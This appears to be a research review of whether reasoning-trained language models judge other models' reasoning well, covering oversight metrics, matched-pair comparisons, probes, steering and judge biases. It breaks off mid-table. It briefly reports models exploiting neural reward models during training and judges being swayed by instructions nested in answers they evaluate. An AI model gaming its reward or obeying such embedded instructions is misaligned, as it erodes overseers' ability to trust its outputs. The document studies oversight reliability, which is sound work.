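# Are reasoning-trained models better or worse overseers of other models' reasoning?

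## Reasoning models, overseers and how oversight is scored

Developers now use large language models to check other models' work. A model in this role is an *overseer*. It may grade answers on a benchmark, pick the best of several solutions, or supply the reward for training another model. Human experts can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can hire enough of them to read everything that models write.

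Many overseers are *reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ and OpenAI's o-series. These models have learned, mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to reason at length in writing before they answer. This training rewards solving problems, so a model that solves hard problems well may not be good at judging other models' solutions to them. An overseer can also fail in ways that a solver can't, such as excusing a bad step or objecting to a good one.

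Oversight here means checking whether each step in a model's reasoning follows and whether its answer is right. Other safety work has models read another model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, such as a plan to deceive the user. A model can reason correctly toward a malicious goal or make an honest mistake, so skill at one kind of checking is weak evidence of skill at the other.

### What reasoning training rewards

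A *chain of thought*, or trace, is the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Ordinary models will write one if asked. The classic way to ask is to add "Let's think step by step" to the question, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Prompting alone can help an overseer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 6 with a chain-of-thought prompt. The drop is large, although 20 trials is a very small sample.

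Reasoning training changes the weights. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1 and its experimental forerunner R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, began R1-Zero from a base model, meaning one that has so far only learned to predict text. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then gave each attempt a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. For maths the program compared the answer with a known one; for code it ran test cases. The training algorithm turned each reward $r_i$ into an advantage relative to the group:

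$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 reach the right answer. Each of those 4 gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other 12 gets about −0.6. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any bad step that didn't prevent a right answer.

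The method made R1-Zero much better at solving problems. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew longer and began to include re-checking and changes of approach that nobody had explicitly taught it.

None of that reward depends on whether the steps are valid, so flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer can still earn it. Guo and colleagues deliberately kept neural reward models, including ones that score steps, out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had human experts mark errors in solutions from ordinary Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and 51.8% did on the olympiad-level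 problems of Omni-MATH. These figures don't describe the traces of reasoning models, but they show how much bad reasoning a final-answer reward can let through on hard problems.

### What an overseer has to do

Names for overseers overlap a good deal. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, list graders, assessors, critics, verifiers, examiners and reward models under a single heading. The task matters more than the name, and an invented example is enough to show the main ones. A grower has 12 crates of 20 apples. 15% of the apples have bruises, and she sells the rest at $0.50 each. How much does she take? A model answers:

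1. 12 × 20 = 240 apples.
2. 15% of 240 is 36 bruised apples.
3. 240 − 36 = 214 good apples.
4. 214 × $0.50 = $107.

Step 3 is wrong. There are 204 good apples, and the grower takes $102.

**Choosing between two answers.** The overseer sees this solution beside another that ends in $102, and has to pick the $102 one. An overseer that picks the better of two answers, or scores a single answer, is called a *judge*. Random guessing is right half the time, and a judge can also pick the right answer for a poor reason, such as its neater layout.

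**Passing or failing a solution.** The overseer sees only the solution above and should fail it. An overseer with this task is called a *verifier*. A verifier can also give a graded score. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), the overseer writes its reasoning and then a "1" for correct or a "0" for incorrect, and the relative probability of those two tokens gives a score between 0 and 1.

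**Locating the first wrong step.** The overseer names the first step that contains an error, such as "step 3". Zheng and colleagues built the ProcessBench benchmark from 3,400 expert-marked solutions. It uses this task, with a special response for solutions that have no error.

The right response is less clear when the overseer must **list every wrong step**. Step 3 belongs on the list, but step 4 may not, because it correctly multiplies a wrong number from earlier. ProcessBench stops at the first error because annotators can reasonably disagree about how to judge steps that follow from a false premise.

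Two kinds of overseer check individual steps. A *critic* is a general model prompted to locate errors, and it can explain its objections. A *process reward model* is trained on step labels and gives each step a correctness score, usually without written reasoning. For the apple problem, it might return 0.98, 0.95, 0.08 and 0.40. The user then has to choose the score below which a step is flagged.

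### Scoring the overseer

Suppose a critic has to list the wrong steps in the apple solution and flags steps 2 and 3. We'll treat step 4 as sound for now.

- The *detection rate* is the share of flawed steps that the critic flags: 1 of 1, or 100%. *Recall* is another name for the same quantity.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound steps that it wrongly flags: 1 of 3, or 33%.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right: 1 of 2, or 50%.
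- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low: $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67$.

If step 4 counts as flawed, the detection rate falls to 50%, the false-alarm rate rises to 50%, and F1 drops to 0.5, although the critic's flags are the same. Under ProcessBench's rules, the same critic gets no credit because only its earliest flag, on step 2, counts. Scores from different task formats are therefore not comparable, even when the metrics have the same name.

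ProcessBench's F1, for example, combines two accuracies over whole solutions: $a_{\text{err}}$, the share of flawed solutions in which the overseer correctly identifies the first error, and $a_{\text{ok}}$, the share of sound solutions that it passes.

$$F1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{err}}\, a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}$$

F1 is designed to give zero to an overseer that passes everything, which has $a_{\text{ok}} = 100\%$ and $a_{\text{err}} = 0$. An overseer that passes too much, with accuracies of 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones, gets an F1 of 72. An overseer that objects too much, with those accuracies reversed, gets the same score. F1 alone therefore can't measure *leniency*, the tendency to pass doubtful steps, which is separate from the ability to tell good steps from bad.

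Another weakness of precision is that it depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. If an overseer catches 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, 89% of its flags are right when half the solutions are flawed, but only 30% are right when one in twenty is. Flawed solutions make up 52% of ProcessBench's GSM8K portion and 76% of its Omni-MATH portion, probably far more than an overseer of a strong model would see in practice.

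Papers differ in what they count as a "positive". Above, a positive is a flag. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* counts a verdict of "correct" as a positive when it compares step-by-step with whole-solution checking, so "higher precision but lower recall" there describes a stricter overseer, which passes fewer solutions and is more often right when it passes one.

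### Three causes of a better score

A reasoning model might mark better than an ordinary model for several reasons. The *training* itself may have taught it something useful for checking, such as a habit of re-deriving results. The extra *computation* may also explain the difference, since the reasoning model wrote thousands of words before its verdict, and perhaps any model would improve if allowed to do the same. Or the cause could be *skill* at the underlying problems, because a model that can work out $102 for itself has little trouble rejecting $107.

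If reasoning models are better overseers because they use more computation, a cheap ordinary model given more computation would do as well. If they are better because they are more skilled at solving the problems, their advantage should fade on problems they can't solve, which is where people most need help.

No single comparison separates all three.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | What still varies |
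|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Size, architecture, pretraining | Reasoning training, other later training, computation, skill |
| Thinking mode on or off | The weights, and so all training | Computation, and whether the model solves the problem on the way |
| Equal computation | The budget for each verdict | Training and skill |
| Reference answer for both models | Much of the benefit of skill | Training and computation |

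A *matched pair* is two models of the same family or base, one with reasoning training and one without. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use such pairs in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, and find that the reasoning models are more accurate judges but show strong biases towards superficial quality. Using matched pairs rules out the least interesting explanations, such as one model being bigger, but doesn't separate the three causes from each other.

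*Thinking mode* is a setting that controls whether a model reasons before it answers. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares the same model with the setting on and off, and reports the change in judging accuracy and the ratio of tokens used. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from what the model does while judging. This comparison can't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both modes.

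Some comparisons described as tests of thinking mode actually compare matched pairs of separate models. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a study of judges that handle both images and text, includes both kinds of comparison. InternVL3.5 switches modes within one set of weights, while Qwen3-VL comes as separate Instruct and Thinking models. The amount of reasoning also varies between models when thinking mode is on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the average ranged from 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

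The most useful single set of numbers comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, who measured computation as well as accuracy. Their judge was Qwen3-4B, a small model with a thinking mode, and its task was to choose the better of two answers. On the reasoning portion of RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, the results were:

| Setting | Accuracy | Relative computation |
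|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 77.06% | 1.00 |
| Thinking off, several verdicts combined | 77.77% | 3.00 |
| Thinking off, with a reference answer | 85.65% | 1.55 |
| Thinking on | 96.08% | 2.45 |

Combining repeated verdicts took more computation than thinking did, but gained less than one point, compared with 19 for thinking. So the benefit depends on how the model uses the extra computation, not just on how much it uses. Providing a reference answer recovered a little under half of the gain from thinking, which suggests that knowing the solution accounts for a good part of the benefit. The true share could be higher, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references and some may have been wrong. A reference solution also helped in Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 test, where it cut the failures to 3 in 20. But an overseer may not use an ability it has. The same researchers found a basic problem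 that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but misjudged when shown wrong answers.

An ordinary model gains more from extra computation when the task requires closer checking. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares critics on ProcessBench, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached an F1 of 45.0 and its reasoning counterpart QwQ-32B reached 74.5. When the ordinary model judged each step in a separate call, its score rose to 60.0, closing about half the gap. The solutions average between seven and eight steps, so this used more computation, though seven or eight short critiques may still use less than one long QwQ trace. Judging each step separately also raised QwQ's score, to 79.3.

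### Why matched pairs are only roughly matched

The gap between 45.0 and 74.5 may not be due only to reasoning training and the computation it leads to, because QwQ-32B was not built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. According to Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card, it started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, followed by supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and reinforcement learning. The two models therefore share a base, but each had training that the other lacked. *Compact Reasoning*, a news summary of the release, reports that the reinforcement learning had two stages, and that the first covered maths and code and gave no partial credit for intermediate steps. Alibaba also built in agent capabilities such as tool use. If QwQ has a fault as a judge, reasoning training may have introduced it, or the instruction tuning that QwQ never received may have removed it from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

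DeepSeek's pair has the same problem, though it is better documented. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* confirms that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, and that R1 reused some of V3's non-reasoning training data. R1 then went through several stages that have little to do with solving maths problems, including reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues tested the model between stages. Between the end of the first reasoning-focused reinforcement learning and the finished R1, the competition maths score rose from 74.0% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how much a judge likes a model's answers, rose from 55.8% to 87.6%. Most of the later change was in the style of the answers, and style could well affect how a model judges. The reward model for helpfulness was also trained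 on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. R1's training therefore reflects V3's preferences as a judge, which makes the two an odd choice for an independent comparison.

R1-Zero and its base model differ only in reinforcement learning on checkable problems, so in principle they are the cleanest pair to compare. But neither is much use as an overseer. The base model has had no training in following instructions, and R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, against 83.3% for the finished R1.

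## Does learning to solve problems teach a model to check another's work?

The argument for using reasoning models as overseers depends on four premises:

1. Rewarding right answers teaches a model to check its own steps.
2. This checking finds real errors.
3. The skill carries over to text that another model wrote.
4. The model uses the skill when it has to judge a solution instead of producing one.

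If one of them fails, a reasoning model may still be a good overseer for a different reason, such as being able to solve the problem itself and compare answers, but it would then make mistakes in different cases.

### Learning to check from right answers alone

A reward for final answers could plausibly teach checking. If a model makes a mistake partway through a problem, then re-reads its work and fixes it, it gets the reward, and training makes re-reading more likely. But a model can also get more reward by making fewer mistakes, without checking anything. And since every step in a successful attempt gets equal credit, training reinforces a needless "wait, let me check" as much as one that led the model to correct an error.

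Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested the premise directly. They took three small Qwen2.5 models and trained one copy of each to solve maths problems, with a reward for the right final answer. They trained another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both copies had 1,000 steps of the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. All the models then judged solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. Their accuracy was:

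| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems had almost no effect on the smallest model's judging and made the middle model's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving doesn't bring better checking, but their largest model is evidence against this, since it gained almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. Three sizes are too few to show whether the benefit grows with scale, which matters because most reasoning models that people use as overseers have far more than 7 billion parameters. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) addresses the same concern about "superficial self-reflection" by adding a separate reward for verification while the model learns to solve.

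Reasoning training might also work by making a model use a checking ability that it already has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions: in the user's message, or in the model's own half-finished reply. A model that fixes "1 + 1 is 3" when the user writes it, but lets it stand in its own reply, clearly doesn't lack the arithmetic. Tsui defined the blind spot as

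$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

so that 0 means the position makes no difference and 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, with no training at all. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples that contained corrections cut it by 76.0%.

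Tsui traces the blind spot to the training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical examples in two large sets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also reports self-correction in every model it covers, including those without reasoning training, although only R1 kept its accuracy when the researchers inserted errors. So reasoning training seems to make models check themselves much more often, but the evidence that it makes each check better is weaker.

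### Whether the checks find real errors

When researchers insert an error themselves, they know what the model should catch. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write an arithmetic error for each problem, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and inserted it into the tested model's thinking. The model continued from there, and the researchers graded its thinking and its final answer separately.

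They tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained on R1's outputs. On grade-school problems, the R1-trained models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the error remained in their thinking and had made its conclusion wrong. In one case, the thinking ended at $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The R1-trained models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of harder ones.

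Phan and colleagues call the silent recovery "hidden self-correction". A more mundane explanation is that the model ignores its thinking and solves the problem again in the final answer. They tested this by hiding the question from the model and, separately, by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery persisted in both tests. These results weaken the mundane explanation, but a trace usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so hiding the question may not prevent the model from solving it again.

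The models did much worse with their own errors. Without inserted errors, at most 1.9% of cases had a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer, partly because the thinking was rarely wrong. But even among the grade-school traces that did reach a wrong conclusion, only about 5% to 11% led to a right answer. Tsui similarly found that models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own natural errors when these were presented as a user's. Natural errors are probably harder to catch because they often occur in problems the model can't solve, while errors are often inserted into problems it can. An overseer mostly has to deal with natural errors, so tests with inserted ones probably overestimate how well it will do.

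#### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for the recovery inside the network. At each word or part of a word, a model computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. The researchers collected pairs of runs on the same question, both with a right final answer: one whose thinking was sound, and one whose thinking contained an uncorrected error. They averaged the hidden states over the final answer in each run and took the mean difference across $N$ questions:

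$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\left(h_{\text{error}}(q) - h_{\text{sound}}(q)\right)$$

This is the *critique vector*. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "however". *Steering* means adding a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states while the model works. It tests whether the vector affects behaviour or only correlates with it.

Steering with $+v$ raised the models' accuracy at finding the wrong step in flawed ProcessBench solutions by about 5 points, while steering with $-v$ lowered it. In one arithmetic trace, the largest R1 model re-checked 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 and approved it, but caught the error when steered. The models might have become better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, or they might only have had a greater tendency to report errors. Qwen3-4B accepted fewer sound solutions when steered, which points to the second explanation. F1 rose overall, but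 F1 alone can't distinguish between the two.

#### What a probe can read

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to see what information those states contain. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 100 maths problems to predict whether a trace would reach a wrong answer. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

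On new problems, the probe scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model, and 0.852 for the reasoning model. Yuan and colleagues call the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in their summary, but it is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Stated confidence was far less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. They interpret this to mean that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in them.

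The data don't fully support that reading, especially for reasoning models. The probe already scored 0.79 on Qwen2.5-3B's first step, before any error appeared in the text, so it may be detecting how hard the problem is. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem. In the ordinary models they tested, wrong traces still got higher error scores. In the reasoning model, only 14 problems had both kinds of trace, and the difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction. The 0.852 could therefore mostly reflect difficulty. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the signal is absent from the text, because a text classifier scored only 0.59 on the first step. But that classifier used word frequencies, and a competent reader would do better.

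Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, without much success. Steering added at most 4 points of accuracy. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, against 75% for a simple majority vote. Copying hidden states from a correct trace into a wrong one made the output worse, and at one setting reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. The apparent conflict with the critique vector results may arise because the two teams steered different kinds of model along different directions. Yuan and colleagues used a direction that predicts failure, while Phan and colleagues used one from runs in which the model had recovered. The critique vector's gains were also modest on ordinary problems without inserted errors.

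#### Doubting a correct solution

A good checker must also accept correct work. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, took three reasoning models' traces on problems from a hard mathematics competition and inserted the full correct solution at successive points, worded as if the model had just thought of it. The models often carried on for thousands of words, doubted the solution, and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. One accepted it nearly 3,000 tokens later with the remark "But perhaps given the time I have". The paper gives no overall rejection rate, so the experiment shows that the failure happens but not how often. It does suggest that some of the doubt in these traces has little to do with whether anything is wrong, a habit that would produce false alarms in an overseer.

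### From a model's own text to another's

The best evidence on whether learning to solve problems carries over to checking comes from BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark that has outlasted the models it was built to test. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 traces from Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each. The five tasks, which include sorting words alphabetically and closing brackets in the right order (the "Dyck languages" task), need care but no expertise. In one trace, PaLM 2 has to sort four words and drops "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were.

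The models of 2023 were bad at finding mistakes in a reasoning trace, but they could usually repair the trace once Tyen and colleagues told them where the mistake was. GPT-4 was the best at finding mistakes, and it named the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. Asking for more reasoning didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on tracking shuffled objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra check is another chance to flag a sound step.

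Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata repeated the test with reasoning models in their 2026 paper, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table compares some of their results with the two GPT-4 results from 2023 in which the model gave verdicts without reasoning first.

| Task | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, step by step | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | QwQ-32B | o3 |
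|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1% | 44.3% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 66.7% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 42.7% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 65.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 64.3% |

The improvement since 2023 is large, and the best models score close to the maximum on arithmetic and object tracking. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from reasoning training. The retest uses GPT-4's whole-trace result as its baseline, which is weaker overall than its step-by-step result. When GPT-4 judged step by step, it already matched QwQ on logical deduction. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs scored only 25.0% on that task, below GPT-4 with either prompt.

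The two Qwen3-30B models are a matched pair, so they give a better comparison. The Thinking model scored 23 points higher than the Instruct model on Dyck languages and 20 points higher on logical deduction, but less than 1 point higher on arithmetic and on object tracking. Most of the progress on those last two tasks since GPT-4 must therefore have come from something else. On word sorting the gap was 48 points, but the Instruct model's score of 2.8% is below what random guessing among about a dozen steps would give. It probably had some systematic problem with that task beyond failing to see mistakes.

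#### Seven ways to disturb a trace

The same team also tested how reasoning models cope when someone tampers with their thinking. They chose problems in maths, science and logic that all nine of their models had solved, and cut each model's trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They then made one of seven changes:

- *Harmless:* add a correct step from another model, or paraphrase everything so far.
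- *Noise:* scramble the last step with random characters, or replace it with a Wikipedia paragraph.
- *Misleading:* add a wrong step, add a false mathematical fact, or switch to the start of an unrelated chain of thought.

Each model continued eight times from each altered trace and counted as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models were nearly always robust. The strongest stayed above 99% robustness even after five successive wrong steps, with room to reason between them. However, recovery could require much longer reasoning. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ's traces 167% longer on average.

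Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, even though it kept the meaning. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". The paraphrase removed many of these, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in fewer than 8% of sentences. Its traces became shorter and its answers less accurate. So a model's checking depends partly on the tone of the text it is continuing, which is worrying for an overseer that has to read confident prose.

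In a further experiment, one model continued another's disturbed trace. QwQ reached the right answer 97.1% of the time when continuing the weakest model's trace and 99.3% when continuing its own. The weakest model did so 67.1% of the time from QwQ's trace and 65.3% from its own. Accuracy depended much more on the capability of the model continuing the trace than on which model had written it. This supports the claim that the skill carries over to another model's reasoning, but every model could solve these problems, and a model can recover without noticing the error.

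The blind spot Tsui reports is another reason to doubt how much reasoning training improves oversight. Ordinary models had trouble with errors in their own replies, but much less trouble with the same errors in a user's message. An overseer normally receives another model's solution in a user's message, so reasoning training may fix a weakness that has little effect on oversight.

The PaLM 2 traces in BIG-Bench Mistake are also easier to check than modern ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' errors are harder to catch because they build consistently on an early mistake, whereas weak models contradict themselves. The pattern was the same when reasoning models did the judging.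 A high score on BIG-Bench Mistake is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would check its contemporaries' work.

### Judging without reading the steps

A judge that can solve the apple problem can reject the wrong solution without looking at step 3. If judges generally work this way, skill at solving problems does help them, but they are comparing answers rather than checking reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues found that their judges, mostly models without reasoning training, tended to write their own solution and compare it with the one they were judging. As problems got harder, more of the judges' solutions were wrong, and they rejected correct work more often. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

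Comparing answers also fails when bad reasoning reaches a right answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) presents olympiad solutions of this kind, and its list of errors includes testing a few examples in place of a general proof. Comparing answers would pass all of these solutions. In the olympiad-level part of ProcessBench, half of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, and comparing answers would pass those too.

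Even a judge that reads the steps may fill in gaps instead of flagging them. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), QwQ concluded that a system was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers, but never cited the rule needed to link these facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges passed it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. A judge that knows the solution well may be especially prone to filling in such gaps.

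Some researchers instruct verifiers not to re-solve the problem. A prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026), for example, tells the model to inspect the given steps and allows it only a single trivial derivation of its own. Asking the model to locate the error is a stronger remedy, because a final answer alone doesn't show where the error is. But on tasks like word sorting, a model can still redo the whole procedure and compare the two versions line by line. That works much less well for a proof, because a valid proof may take a route the judge didn't think of.

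Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, measured the gap between solving and checking more directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge single steps from its own solutions to problems it usually solved. Half of the steps were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model judged 64.4% of the steps correctly on grade-school problems and 55.4% on the harder MATH500 set. It is not a reasoning-trained model, but the result shows that being able to solve a problem can help very little in spotting a wrong step in a solution.

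They then trained the model with a game for three players. A *prover* solves a problem. If its answer is wrong, a *helpful critic* points to the mistake. If its answer is right, a *misleading critic* invents one. The prover doesn't know which critic it faces, and must decide whether to revise. Its reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{final answer right}] + \eta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{first answer right}]$$

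where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and $\eta$ is a bonus for getting it right straight away. The helpful critic earns a point when the prover moves from a wrong answer to a right one, and the misleading critic when it moves the other way. A prover that always gives in loses to the misleading critic, and one that never gives in can't profit from the helpful one. Both critics turned out to be necessary. With either one missing, rechecking did the model more harm than good on a separate test of self-correction.

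After two rounds, accuracy at judging steps rose to 69.3% on the grade-school problems and 67.5% on MATH500. Wang and colleagues compared this with expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The two methods made the model about equally good at solving problems. But on MATH500, training on criticism through the game raised the F1 for judging steps from 64.4 to 71.4, while expert iteration raised it to 67.4, a little under half the improvement. The comparison is limited because GPT-4o located the errors in the test. Every step also came from the model's own solutions, so the results don't show how much of the gain would carry over to another model's work.

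## Accuracy and bias when related models judge with and without reasoning

Several teams have compared related models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning usually makes them more accurate at choosing the better of two answers, especially for maths and code. But on one small benchmark of tempting wrong answers, reasoning models do worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

### Four matched pairs

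Huang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of two newer Qwen3 models. RewardBench and JudgeBench measure general accuracy. JudgeBench is harder, and half of it consists of college-level knowledge questions. The other columns are explained below.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Reversal rate | BiasBench | LLMBar |
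|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 89.74 → 91.18 | 84.19 → 80.48 | 87.80 → 95.24 | 81.25 → 65.00 | 76.49 → 79.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 89.31 → 91.05 | 60.40 → 79.75 | 83.19 → 91.11 | 82.50 → 67.50 | 67.71 → 79.31 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.88 → 92.01 | 74.00 → 83.87 | 95.67 → 97.44 | 81.25 → 77.50 | 59.25 → 83.07 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct → Thinking | 88.96 → 92.90 | 79.45 → 82.42 | 82.50 → 91.18 | 80.00 → 75.00 | 64.55 → 77.55 |

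Every reasoning model beat its partner on RewardBench, but only by 1 to 4 points, and the ordinary models already scored near 90%. Results varied much more on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. QwQ scored 19 points higher than its partner, which was only 10 points better than guessing, while R1 scored 4 points lower than its partner, V3. V3, an ordinary model, had the highest JudgeBench score of all eight models, at 84.19%.

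R1 did worse on the knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to R1's "zero" training approach, which they link to hallucination. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because the finished R1, unlike R1-Zero, had several other kinds of training. A more important reason may be that reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks. *Reasoning Is Not Free* describes a JudgeBench question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, which a Qwen3 judge got right without thinking and wrong with it. When thinking, the judge first chose its own answer, the option with a 128 Hz tuning fork, and then marked down the better response for choosing a different one.

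To test whether judges follow instructions, Huang and colleagues collected pairs in which human annotators preferred answer A overall but rated answer B higher on one dimension, such as verbosity. The judge first compared the answers overall, and then on that dimension alone. The *reversal rate* measures how often it changed its choice as instructed:

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks A overall and B on the dimension}}{\text{pairs where it picks A overall}}$$

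All four reasoning models reversed correctly more often than their partners. The test is fairly easy, since reversing correctly on verbosity only requires noticing which answer is longer, but it shows that reasoning models can set aside their overall preference when told to. Three of the four also resisted instructions hidden in the answers better on average than their partners did, while QwQ was slightly worse.

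### The reversal on BiasBench

Zheng and colleagues gave the name *verbosity bias* to a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. To test for it, they took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and made them longer by repetition. Length is one of several superficial features that can mislead a judge. *OffsetBias* (2024) introduced a benchmark for six of them, which Huang and colleagues call BiasBench. Each item pairs a good answer with a worse one that has a tempting feature:

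- *Length:* the worse answer is longer.
- *Concreteness:* it has more specific-sounding detail, such as figures and technical terms.
- *Continuation:* it carries on the user's text instead of doing what the user asked.
- *Missing text:* the user forgot to include a text, and the worse answer pretends to have read it.
- *Familiar knowledge:* it repeats something well known that doesn't fit the question.
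- *Nested instruction:* it obeys an instruction inside the text that the user wanted the model to work on.

All four reasoning models scored lower than their partners on BiasBench. The benchmark is tiny, though. *OffsetBias* reports 160 judgments, which fits 80 pairs shown in both orders, and Huang and colleagues' percentages match whole numbers of items out of 80. The results for the two older pairs therefore convert back into counts:

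| Tempting feature | Items | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
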